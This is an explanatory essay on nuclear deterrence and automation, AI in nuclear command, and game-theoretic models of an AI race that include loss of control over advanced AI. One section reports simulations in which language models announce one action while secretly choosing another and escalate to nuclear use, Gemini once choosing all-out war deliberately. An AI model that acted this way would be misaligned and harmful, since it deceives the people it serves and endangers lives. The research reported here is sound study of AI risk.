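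Kahn thought a good deterrent should be frightening, hard to stop, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident and controllable. The doomsday machine met most of these criteria, perhaps better than real weapons did, but he rejected it because nobody could control it. If deterrence failed even once, the machine would kill too many people, and too automatically. Nearly everyone Kahn asked refused to risk the whole human race to prevent an attack, which raised the awkward question of how many deaths they would risk for ordinary deterrence.

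Such a machine would add little where deterrence already works best. In Schelling's brinkmanship example, a state gives way once it sees more than a 5 percent chance of war. A government planning to destroy American cities could hardly expect a lower chance of retaliation than that. Threats to start a nuclear war over another country's border are less believable, so a government making one has more to gain from handing the decision to a machine.

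### Perimeter

The Soviet system called Perimeter, nicknamed Dead Hand, went into service in the mid-1980s. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected them, it checked its communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. The officer could then launch special rockets to broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles. Some form of the system may still be active.

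Perimeter was closer to Eisenhower's predelegation than to Kahn's machine, because a person still had to act. It also waited for actual explosions, so none of the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 could have set it off, and in that respect it was safer than launching on warning. It could still have been wrong if, for example, a nuclear accident had happened while the link to Moscow was down, and then only the officer could have prevented a launch.

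The Soviets did not announce Perimeter, and most people in the West first heard of it in 1993, when Bruce Blair wrote about it. The film mocks this kind of secrecy. But Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, later said that Perimeter was partly meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that someone would retaliate if the attack turned out to be real. The secrecy seems less foolish on this account, because the system could restrain Soviet leaders without the Americans knowing about it.

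A simple calculation shows how much difference it could make. Let *q* be the chance that an alarm is real, and *d* the chance that waiting would make retaliation impossible. Suppose a leader thinks that starting a war by mistake would be just as bad as failing to retaliate. Launching at once is then the better choice only if *qd* is greater than 1 − *q*, or

*q* > 1/(1 + *d*).

If *d* is 0.9, the leader should launch once the alarm is more than 53 percent likely to be real. If Perimeter reduces *d* to 0.05, the threshold rises to 95 percent. In the earlier example of a severe crisis, an alarm was 91 percent likely to be real, so a leader who had Perimeter would wait, while one who lacked it would launch.

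It is uncertain how much Perimeter calmed anyone in practice. The claim that it did comes from people who built the system and had reason to present it favorably. Moscow still had the option of launching on warning in 1995, about ten years after Perimeter went into service, when the Norwegian rocket alarm reached Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. The secrecy was also risky, because an American planner who had never heard of Perimeter might have thought that killing the Soviet leaders would prevent retaliation.

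### An automated threat over Estonia

The Soviet Union built Perimeter to retaliate after an attack. The American political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz asked whether an aggressor could use automation to make a nuclear threat more believable. A computer will not hold back from a suicidal attack unless someone has programmed it to, so a leader who hands over the decision is a little like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

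They asked British people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin will make the final decision, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order.

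The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, about half of whom read each version. On average, those who read about the automated threat put the chance that Russia would carry it out 12.3 percentage points higher than the others did. They were also more willing to back down. Twenty percent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent of the others. But they put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by accident over 13 points higher.

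The automated version in that experiment included a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence for a second experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. The automated threat was again more believable, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 they presented both versions to 117 members of parliament (MPs). Support for crossing Putin's line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated, a net change of ten or eleven MPs. A working paper on the same study, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), also reports how the MPs responded to a vague public warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons.

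| MPs' average answer | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line** | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| **Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale)** | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| **Chance of accidental use** | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more believable, which is odd if automation works by making threats believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, and so more cautious, when a computer was in charge, because nobody can bargain with it. Or they may have expected backing down to be easier to justify to voters. The table also shows that Putin gained more from making an explicit nuclear threat than from automating it.

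The experiment probably overstates what a real government could gain, because it told respondents that the system was switched on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a real government would struggle to prove this. It would not show an enemy the source code, for fear of revealing a weakness, and if automated threats worked, governments without such a system would have a reason to pretend they had one. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim might still have some effect, especially if it came from an autocrat who was losing a war and was known to distrust his generals.

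A threat can also be too risky for the country making it. In Schelling's example, a threat is worth making only if the chance of war is below 5 percent when the other side gives way. The MPs thought there was more than a 25 percent chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by accident even if NATO stayed behind the line. They were guessing, and the use of one nuclear weapon might not lead to all-out war. But if the real risk were anywhere near that high, Putin's threat would be a bad gamble for Russia, whether or not retaliation was automated.

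### An American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American defence analysts, argued that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They worried that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones could leave a president too little time to respond. An attack might kill the country's leaders or cut their communications before anyone ordered a response. If Russia or China believed that such an attack could work, deterrence would be weaker.

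The concern about time is reasonable. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Peter W. Singer, an American writer on military technology, explains that new hypersonic weapons can manoeuvre around sensors, so governments detect them later, even though the weapons are not much faster than ordinary long-range missiles. Later detection could cut the time to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

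Automation is a risky way to solve this problem, particularly if the machine acts on a warning instead of waiting for explosions. A computer programmed to retaliate against the missiles that NORAD's screens falsely showed in November 1979 would have started a war. Better software might reduce false alarms, and some analysts support using AI in early warning for that reason. But engineers usually improve such software by training it on large numbers of real examples, and there are no real examples of a nuclear attack on a nuclear power.

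Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) distinguishes systems that follow fixed rules from neural networks, which learn patterns from data. A rules-based system like Perimeter always responds the same way to the same inputs, so engineers can check its logic in advance. They have a much harder time predicting what a neural network will do in a situation its training data didn't cover. An enemy, or a third party who wanted a war, might be able to deceive or hack either kind of system.

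Most analysts who are hopeful about AI in other parts of the nuclear system still reject automatic launch. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who think AI could strengthen nuclear stability, wrote in 2021, "We cannot outsource nuclear decision-making."

Schwartz and Horowitz think a state would do better to strengthen its second-strike forces than to automate retaliation. The United States already has such forces in its submarines, so it can wait before responding. The danger remains that nobody would be alive to give the order, which was the reason for predelegation in the 1950s. Predelegation has its own risks, but a commander can at least take time to find out what has happened. The case for a dead hand is stronger for a country with few missiles and no safe submarines, but such a country would probably have less reliable warning systems.

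### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises to test how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would act as leaders of nuclear-armed superpowers. The models were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each model faced each of the others six times and itself once, in disputes over, for example, territory or an ally.

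On every turn, each model predicted the other's next move, announced an intended action and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one it announced. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. The program told only that model that the change was an accident, so the games included the kind of misunderstanding that Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe.

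In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert. The AI Frontiers article repeats a widely reported claim that misstates this figure, saying the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". The table shows how often each model went further than signalling. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| Highest level reached, out of 14 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
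|---|---|---|---|
| **Tactical nuclear use or beyond** | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| **Threat of strategic nuclear attack or beyond** | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| **All-out nuclear war** | 0 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times by accident, when the program escalated the already extreme actions it had chosen. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately by the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike.

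Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to its starting position, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when the scenario set a deadline. It won six out of eight of those games, and its peak escalation was typically above the threat of a strategic attack. In games without a deadline, it usually went no further than nuclear posturing and lost all four against other models. Its rivals had come to predict restraint, and some still did just before GPT-5.2 attacked. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

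The models could describe a security dilemma but did not always act accordingly. In one game Claude wrote that the two sides "may be misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning", and it de-escalated. In another it described a dangerous spiral and then launched a large nuclear campaign, on the grounds that backing down would encourage rivals everywhere. The models were presumably trained on Jervis and Schelling, or at least on a lot of text influenced by them, so what they wrote is weak evidence that the theories are true.

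For *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn entries from a database of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each structured as a simple game. They then had 15 models make a single choice in each scenario. In one, a defence minister must choose between accepting limits on autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment. On average, the models chose the action that was best for the two sides together 61 percent of the time.

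The figure was 77 percent for chicken, 57 percent for the stag hunt and 47 percent for the prisoner's dilemma. If the concern is mutual suspicion, the stag hunt result is the most worrying, because mistrust is the only good reason not to cooperate in that game. Changes to the game, such as adding a mediator, improved results by up to 31 percent.

The models also differed widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98 percent of the time and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which Payne also tested, both cooperated 91 percent of the time in chicken, the game most like a nuclear standoff, but they usually crossed the nuclear threshold in Payne's simulated crises. A model that looks careful in a one-off written dilemma may therefore behave very differently in a long contest.

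These results are a poor guide to what human leaders would do. Payne's models could not die, and they were playing a game with a winner. In at least one scenario, they were told that an opportunity might not come again. Payne reports that in an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, language models were more aggressive than national security experts who faced the same US-China crisis. But people also take more risks in games than leaders have taken in real crises. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran a series of war games for officers, officials and academics in which some groups could disable part of their opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of those groups launched a nuclear attack.

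The simulations are more useful as a test of AI that might advise leaders. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, argues that AI's most important effect on nuclear strategy will be on how people think about escalation, rather than on launch decisions. If so, it matters that models rarely consider concessions. Kennedy ended the Cuban crisis partly by agreeing to remove missiles from Turkey, and an adviser that never suggested concessions would have served him badly. The models Payne tested are no longer the newest, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, a deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour, which is a good reason to test newer models under time pressure before anyone relies on their advice.

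### Human control of nuclear launch

Singer thinks the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons is a distraction. He argues that politicians are confident in their own judgement and would never give up the most important decision of their lives. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch. Voters in a democracy would punish anyone who proposed handing the decision to a machine.

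He is probably right about full automation, but leaders have given up some of this control before, through predelegation in the United States and Perimeter in the Soviet Union. In both cases, they feared a sudden attack and accepted less control to make retaliation more certain. Weapons that shorten the time to decide could put leaders under the same pressure again.

According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, China, Britain and France have each publicly committed, in some form, to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. In late 2024 President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear war. An American defence law for 2025 also calls for keeping a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions.

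These commitments leave much undefined. Herbert Lin, a Stanford specialist in security and technology, asked in a November 2025 presentation, *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, "What if POTUS is being informed only by screens driven by GPT?" The president would still make the final decision, but the software would have determined what the president knew. Lin also asked whether the phrase covers the assessment of early warnings or only the launch decision itself. Perimeter would arguably satisfy the narrower reading, since it left the last step to an officer in a bunker.

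People also tend to trust a computer's conclusions too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1979 and 1980, officers could compare the sensors and see that they disagreed. If AI software combined all the sensor data into a single assessment, officers might never see such a disagreement. A human could then be in the loop but unable to compare the sensors as those officers did.

It is hard to tell from public sources how far AI has already entered nuclear command systems. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI tools to their nuclear command systems so they can process information faster. Singer says militaries are spending billions on AI, but not on AI for nuclear decisions. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals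 published by the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. The two accounts may be compatible, because software that sorts intelligence or monitors sensors does not decide whether to launch. Published requests are also weak evidence about nuclear projects, which a government would probably keep secret.

Kimball wants the nuclear powers to make a formal, ideally binding commitment to human control, and to discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants them to give up plans for prompt retaliation. Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that governments should judge the risks of AI against a country's whole nuclear posture. The same faulty warning software would be far more dangerous in a country that plans to fire its missiles before they are hit than in one that relies on hidden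 submarines and can wait for the first explosion.

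## Game-theoretic models of a race to advanced AI

A nuclear arsenal mainly threatens its owner's enemies. Advanced AI might also threaten the state that builds it, because its developers could be unable to stop or correct a system that was acting against their wishes. If the system were powerful enough, the winner of the race could suffer as badly as the loser. Several researchers have used game theory to study whether this shared danger would make rivals hold back. Some of their models are about superintelligence and others are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, but the reasoning is much the same.

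### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

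Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But if there are *n* teams, it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, or *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives

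*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or full safety if this is more than 1. Safety falls when there are more teams or more enmity. It rises with *µ*, because cutting corners is less useful when differences in capability are large.

If every team can see the others' capabilities, the most capable team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a fully hostile rival therefore accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. The table shows the overall chance of disaster when *µ* is 2.

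| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the danger in this model because teams that discover they are close competitors cut their precautions. In the missile gap, by contrast, better information was reassuring because it corrected an exaggeration. One exception in the model is that when capability matters little and enmity is low, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than each team knowing only its own. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) also found opposing effects, since states may compete less if they learn they are far apart and harder if they learn they are close.

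Armstrong and his co-authors assume that a disaster is never worse for a team than losing the race. A fully hostile team that expects to lose therefore has nothing to fear from a disaster, which makes recklessness easy to justify. Later models allow a disaster to be much worse than losing.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) responded to Americans who wanted a crash programme, like the wartime Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence before China. They accepted the proposal's main premises but argued that racing would still be a mistake. If superintelligence could overpower any army, rivals would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of such a system could destroy the state that built it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

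Some researchers have concluded that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, restraint has the higher expected payoff when 10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*), which means *q* is above about 11 percent. With payoffs like these, even a poor verification system would give states enough confidence to hold back.

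Another of their examples requires much more trust. The United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it does not build, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. So it builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. Katzke and Futerman are right that verification need not be perfect, but how good it must be depends on payoffs that they do not estimate.

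Katzke and Futerman's argument also depends on the premise, which they do not defend, that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, its abilities would have to improve very suddenly and be great enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent. If the premise is false, there is less reason both to fear a rival's project and to run a crash programme.

They also assume that governments understand the danger and put survival first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. This could be rational, as in the example about China, but people may also pay more attention to a rival than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people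 played a race in which unsafe development was faster and paid more but could lead to a setback. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe development. They chose it more often when their opponent had just done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. However, the researchers had not planned the analysis of opponents' moves in advance, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

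The game is a stag hunt because it assumes a state would rather nobody built superintelligence than build it alone. Katzke and Futerman think any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough to produce this preference. That doesn't follow, because a government might accept a small chance of disaster for a large enough gain.

Finally, each state must be able to tell whether the other is building superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman expect such a project to need enormous data centres that would be hard to hide. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to spread the work over many sites or needed much less computing power.

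### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated how bad a disaster would have to be for a moratorium to be in a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the AI escapes control, both states lose *C*, whichever built it. The risk of losing control is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

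Suppose the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, so *W* is 1. With their standard setting for uncertainty, a state that races against a pausing rival has an 82 percent chance of winning. Its expected payoff is therefore about

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*).

If both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, for an expected payoff of 0.5. Mutual restraint becomes stable when *C* is above about 1.6, meaning that loss of control is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The table shows one state's payoff at three values of *C*.

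| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **It races, its rival pauses** | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| **It pauses, its rival races** | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| **Both race** | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 4, they are in a stag hunt, and a state should pause if it is at least 31 percent confident that its rival will pause too. When *C* is above about 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival races, because the pausing state still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and winning safely prevents the disaster.

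If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, mutual restraint becomes stable at a *C* of about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Inequality between the states can make a moratorium harder to achieve. Suppose *C* is 2 and the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both took the same precautions. The leader should then pause and the other state should race, regardless of what its rival does. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reports a more optimistic result for states that are behind. In its model, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it catches up.

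In Roussel's model, one state still wins the race safely even when both pause, so the moratorium is closer to an agreement to develop superintelligence carefully than to an agreement not to build it. The assumption that pausing removes all the risk is also generous. The 15 percent figure for racing is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, who were not comparing a race with a moratorium.

### How the risk of losing control changes the game

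*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, presents a simpler model in which nobody builds advanced AI if both states hold back. The winner of a race loses control of its AI with probability *p*. A state's payoff is *V* if it wins and keeps control, −*V* if its rival does, and −100 if the winner loses control. If both race, each is equally likely to win. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

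| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −(1 − *p*)*V* − 100*p*, (1 − *p*)*V* − 100*p* |
| **A races** | (1 − *p*)*V* − 100*p*, −(1 − *p*)*V* − 100*p* | −100*p*, −100*p* |

If B holds back, A should race as long as (1 − *p*)*V* is more than 100*p*. The game therefore changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when *p* rises above

*V*/(*V* + 100).

In the stag hunt, A should hold back only if its confidence that B will do the same is above (1 − *p*)*V*/(100*p*). The next table gives this threshold in brackets, as a percentage.

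| Value of winning | *p* = 5% | *p* = 15% | *p* = 30% | *p* = 60% | Game changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***V* = 1** | Stag hunt (19%) | Stag hunt (6%) | Stag hunt (2%) | Stag hunt (1%) | 1% |
| ***V* = 10** | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt (57%) | Stag hunt (23%) | Stag hunt (7%) | 9% |
| ***V* = 25** | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt (58%) | Stag hunt (17%) | 20% |
| ***V* = 100** | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt (67%) | 50% |

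The essay was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence could not work with AGI because building it and "firing" it are the same action, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash thought restraint made sense only if the chance of disaster was well above 50 percent. In the table, this holds only if winning is about as good as losing control is bad. If losing control is ten times worse, the game changes at a 9 percent chance of disaster.

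That does not make an agreement easy. Just above the point where the game changes, a state still has to be almost certain that its rival will cooperate. When *V* is 25 and *p* is 21 percent, for example, it needs 94 percent confidence. Fear of defeat can also raise the required confidence, although it does not affect where the game changes. If *V* is 10 and *p* is 15 percent, increasing the loss from defeat from 10 to 50 leaves the game a stag hunt but raises the confidence needed from 57 to 80 percent.

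Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found a similar boundary in a model where someone is certain to build AGI and states choose only whether to speed up. If the first builder gets 10 and the other gets 2, and speeding up alone raises a state's chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent, its expected gain is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the extra danger lowers each state's expected payoff by less than 2.4, and a stag hunt if it lowers it by more. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also suggests that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

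### When the rival is already racing

In the LessWrong model, the danger of losing control gives a state no reason to hold back if its rival races. If B races, A's payoff includes −100*p* whatever A does, so holding back doesn't reduce that loss and lowers A's payoff by (1 − *p*)*V*.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, found the same cancellation in a model of when rivals would deploy AGI. In what Tan calls the "suicide region", rational players deploy even though they expect the result to be worse than nothing. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger. Tan concludes that limited AI disasters would not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything. Sharing the prize or making developers liable for harm might stop it.

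The harm from a disaster does not cancel out in Roussel's model, because a state that pauses may still win and build the AI safely. The two models therefore differ on whether a careful developer would have a realistic chance against a reckless one. Tan also assumes that the rival is already speeding up, while Abraham and her co-authors study the choice before a race begins. If both models are right, a high risk of disaster can help prevent a race but cannot stop one that has started.

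*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma from the start. It assumes that governments care more about being ahead of a rival than about absolute safety, because defeat seems immediate and loss of control lies in the future. It easily follows that states cut safety to the minimum they can get away with. The main point in dispute is whether governments think that way.

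### Two states, two games

Most of these models assume that both states agree about the risks and rewards. Suppose both put *V* at 25, but A thinks the chance of losing control is 10 percent and B thinks it is 30 percent. A expects to gain 12.5 by racing alone, so it faces the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. B would expect to lose 12.5 by racing alone, so it faces those of a stag hunt. If B knows what A thinks, it will expect A to race and will race too, even though it would have kept an agreement.

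Since A is in a prisoner's dilemma, promises from B would not help. B would have to persuade A that the risk was above 20 percent, or that winning was worth less than A thought. If A put the risk at 25 percent, it would be in a stag hunt and would hold back if it were 75 percent confident that B would too. B would also have to know that A had changed its mind.

Persuading A would be difficult because B wants A to slow down whether or not AI is dangerous, so A has reason to discount B's warnings. A would find it harder to dismiss failures in its own laboratories or experiments it could repeat. Roussel and his co-authors argue that governments see more danger than they used to, and they cite expert statements, opinion polls and new AI safety institutes. But evidence that Americans are worried does not show what Chinese leaders think, or what American leaders would do if they expected to win.

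Progress in safety research could also mean that the game is no longer a stag hunt. If *p* fell from 30 to 10 percent, both states would have a reason to break a previously stable agreement. They might still be better off than before if they would have raced anyway, since each would lose 10 instead of 30 in a race.

### States, copying and the finish line

All these models treat a state as one person with one set of preferences, but a decision that is bad for a country can be good for the people who make it. Roussel and his co-authors mention American politicians, who have to think about the next election. Katzke and Futerman's warning about domestic power creates a more serious problem for their own argument, because a country may have a lot to lose if a few people control superintelligence, but its leader may expect to be one of them. With *p* at 15 percent, a leader who puts *V* at 25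 is in a prisoner's dilemma, even if most citizens would put *V* at 10, which would make the game a stag hunt.

Progress may also be too gradual for anyone to win decisively. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest that an AI might give a state dominance over rivals who are 15 levels behind but not over those who are one level behind. Rivals can stay close by stealing a model or by training their own on its answers. However, AI that speeds up AI research might let a leader pull away.

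Copying makes winning less valuable, which should favour restraint, but it could also replace one large gamble with many small ones. Suppose each step forward gives a temporary lead worth 2 and carries a 1 percent risk of disaster. Each step is a prisoner's dilemma because the risk is below about 2 percent, the level at which the game changes. After 20 steps, the rivals would have run a cumulative 18 percent risk of disaster, and neither would have a lasting lead.

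Repeated rounds give each state a chance to punish a rival for breaking an agreement. Abraham et al. found that the threat of a permanent race could keep both sides careful if careful development benefited them more in the meantime. This threat works best when AGI is probably still many rounds away, and has little effect if the next round may be the last.

The AI race may have no finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody talks of a race to a certain GDP, because a race needs a definite goal. The LessWrong essay treats the first superintelligence as the finish line by assuming that it could stop every later one or make it safe. Without that assumption, a state could safely build the first superintelligence and still suffer when the loser finished its own project.

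This would make the future more dangerous, but it could also strengthen the case for restraint. If both projects continued and each had its own chance *p* of causing a disaster, the danger would no longer cancel out, because a second project would add to it. If *V* were 25 and *p* were above 25 percent, each state would do better to hold back, whatever its rival did.

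## The United States, China and the AI companies: is fear driving a race?

The formal models begin with two rivals who each suspect the other will build advanced AI, but the United States and China may not fit that description. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears the AI safety argument that America must slow down before it builds a machine nobody can control, but can't unless China does, and China won't. He had also met many people in the industry who admitted they were not China experts, then immediately pointed to China to defend American strategy.

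### What American officials say they fear

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In July 2025 the White House released its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, 2026). According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits.

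Other officials talked more about what America could lose. Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose aims differ from its makers'. The China specialist Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent fears a Chinese superintelligence could disable America's nuclear and cyber forces and keep the country permanently subservient.

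Vance and Bessent described fear of loss, while the Action Plan mostly described hope of gain. Jervis looked for private fear in the archives, but nobody outside government can yet do that for the AI race. Public statements are weaker evidence because people can also use the fear to argue for policies they want. Senator Ted Cruz cited China when he argued against "European style regulations", and lobbyists cited it in support of a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Politicians used the missile gap in much the same way, and some of them believed it was real.

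### Chip controls

American policy on computer chips is better evidence, because restricting sales costs money. Companies train advanced AI on thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has limited which chips China can buy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the limits in 2023 to keep Beijing from getting chips "critical for military advantage", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

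Policy has since gone back and forth. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. A year later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. Officials had presumed that they would refuse such sales, but now they would consider each one individually. The rules tightened again in May 2026, when BIS confirmed that the controls cover Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

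One large gap remained, because a Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre in, say, Malaysia without importing any chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to close it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 H200s. This threshold applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading the chips over several sites.

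This rule is a good example of the security dilemma. American officials can sincerely see it as defensive, since it keeps advanced computing away from a rival's armed forces. But the same chips train chatbots and models for medical research, so the rule holds back Chinese industry too. BIS (2026) announced it as a rule on access to "American Super Intelligence Technology". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but a Chinese official could easily take the phrase to mean that America is trying to build superintelligence.

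Chinese writers do object in these terms. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), an article on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, opposes applying the idea of national security too broadly in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. This comes close to describing the security dilemma. But Beijing would want the controls to end whether or not they frightened it, so the complaint does not show how afraid it is.

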